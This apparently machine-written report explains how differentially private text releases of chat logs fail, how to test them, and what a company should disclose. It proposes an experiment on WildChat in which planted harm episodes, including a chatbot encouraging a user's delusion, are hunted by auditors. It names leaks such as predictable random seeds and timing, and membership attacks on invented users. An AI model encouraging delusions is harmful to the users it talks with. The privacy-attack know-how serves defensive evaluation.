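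Habernal also proposes a check that takes little effort. The tester runs the program 10 million times on a list of zeros and 10 million times on a list of ones, guesses from each output which list was the input, and compares the success rate with the limit set by ε. The correct Laplace mechanism passed, and Habernal's reimplementations of ADePT and DPText failed.

The same idea works for word replacement. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and ε = 1, 10 million runs on the word "epilepsy" should return "epilepsy" about 544 times, and 10 million runs on "asthma" should return "epilepsy" about 200 times. If the first count is nearer 1,500, the program is running at ε = 2. A simpler check is to set ε to 0 and confirm that the output does not depend on the input. This check would have exposed the faulty 2018 formula for randomising strings.

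Other mistakes lie outside the mechanism itself:

- The program leaves words it doesn't recognise unchanged, which exposes rare surnames and drug names.
- An engineer produces ten randomised versions and releases the one that reads best, which uses the original text again if he compares them with it.
- The random numbers are predictable. If a snooper can work out the seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random choices, he can repeat those choices and see which words are genuine.
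- The arithmetic leaks. Kifer and colleagues warn that many systems have flaws in how they handle decimal numbers, and that the time a program takes to answer can also reveal private data.

### What to state along with ε

Even a correct ε means little unless the unit of text it covers is also stated. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* labels several of its settings with a base ε of 1 per word. For a whole document of average length, that adds up to an ε of 208 for the Yelp reviews, 304 for the mental-health posts and 77 for the Enron emails.

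Researchers have proposed standard forms for such details. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) designed a "deployment card" and filled it in for 21 real systems in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*. *A Community‐Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Howarth, Altman and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency, proposes a public register. A standard form is needed because existing registers don't always label the unit of privacy clearly, according to *We Need a Standard* (2025). *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) describes registers as a way to press organisations to protect people in earnest and not just for show.

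The card from Nanayakkara and colleagues has three levels of detail, and only the most detailed one includes the exact neighbouring relation, the unprotected quantities and how privacy losses add up. These three items should be compulsory for conversation logs.

| What the company should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The neighbouring relation and the protected distance k | ε = 1 for a token is a far weaker promise than ε = 1 for a user |
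| The total ε, and any δ, for a conversation and for the user with the most text | Losses add up across tokens |
| All releases from the same logs, past and planned | Losses add up across releases |
| What happens to text lengths, times, account identifiers and links between conversations | These can identify a user even if every word is random |
| The vocabulary, where it came from, and what happens to words outside it | A list built from the logs may itself contain users' names |
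| The mechanism, its code and the source of its random numbers | Others can check them, though the seed must stay secret |
| Every other step that used the original text, such as filtering or choosing settings | The proof may not cover these steps |

### An experiment on public chat logs

An experiment on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, could measure how many rare harmful episodes auditors can find in randomised chat logs, without exposing anyone's private logs.

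The organisers would insert 300 episodes of each of four kinds of harm and pair every episode with a harmless twin. The four kinds are a dangerous reply whose wording the auditors know, a reply whose danger depends on one word, a delusion that the chatbot encourages over eight replies, and a harm that is not on the auditors' list. All of this text should be new, because language models may have been trained on WildChat and could restore its original wording from memory.

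They would then prepare several releases from the same logs. One set would use uniform replacement at ε = 7, 10 and 13 per token. Another would use two mechanisms that prefer words of similar meaning, such as MADLIB and 1-Diffractor. They would also prepare private summaries, synthetic conversations, and the intact text with names removed for comparison. Separate teams would search each release. Each team would have the same computing budget, a current language model to restore damaged text, and the limit of 2,000 flags per million. The summaries and synthetic conversations contain no originals to flag, so the teams searching them would report which harms they believe occurred and how often.

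To measure privacy, the organisers would also insert conversations by 1,000 invented users and hold back similar conversations by another 10,000. Attackers would know each user's job, town and one sentence she had typed. They would try to work out whether her conversation is in the release and, if so, what illness she has. Because the users are invented, nobody tries to identify a real person. The organisers should then compare the mechanisms at settings where the attacks succeed equally often, not at equal values of ε.

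The organisers should fix the pass mark in advance. A text release could pass for one kind of harm if the auditors find at least 165 of the 300 episodes, which shows with 95% confidence that they would find more than half. The auditors should also judge the twins nearly as well as the team with the intact text does. For privacy, the attackers should recognise at most 4 of the 1,000 invented users, with false alarms for at most 10 of the 10,000 others. Four successes would show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 1%.

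For uniform replacement, the earlier calculations predict much of the result, including that attackers can find a known sentence as easily as auditors can find a known reply of the same length. No formula predicts the result when a mechanism replaces words with others of similar meaning and a strong language model restores the text, so most of the effort should go into testing that case. Checking 2,000 flags takes about 167 hours per release, and a pilot with one kind of harm and two mechanisms would show whether the full experiment is worth that much reading.
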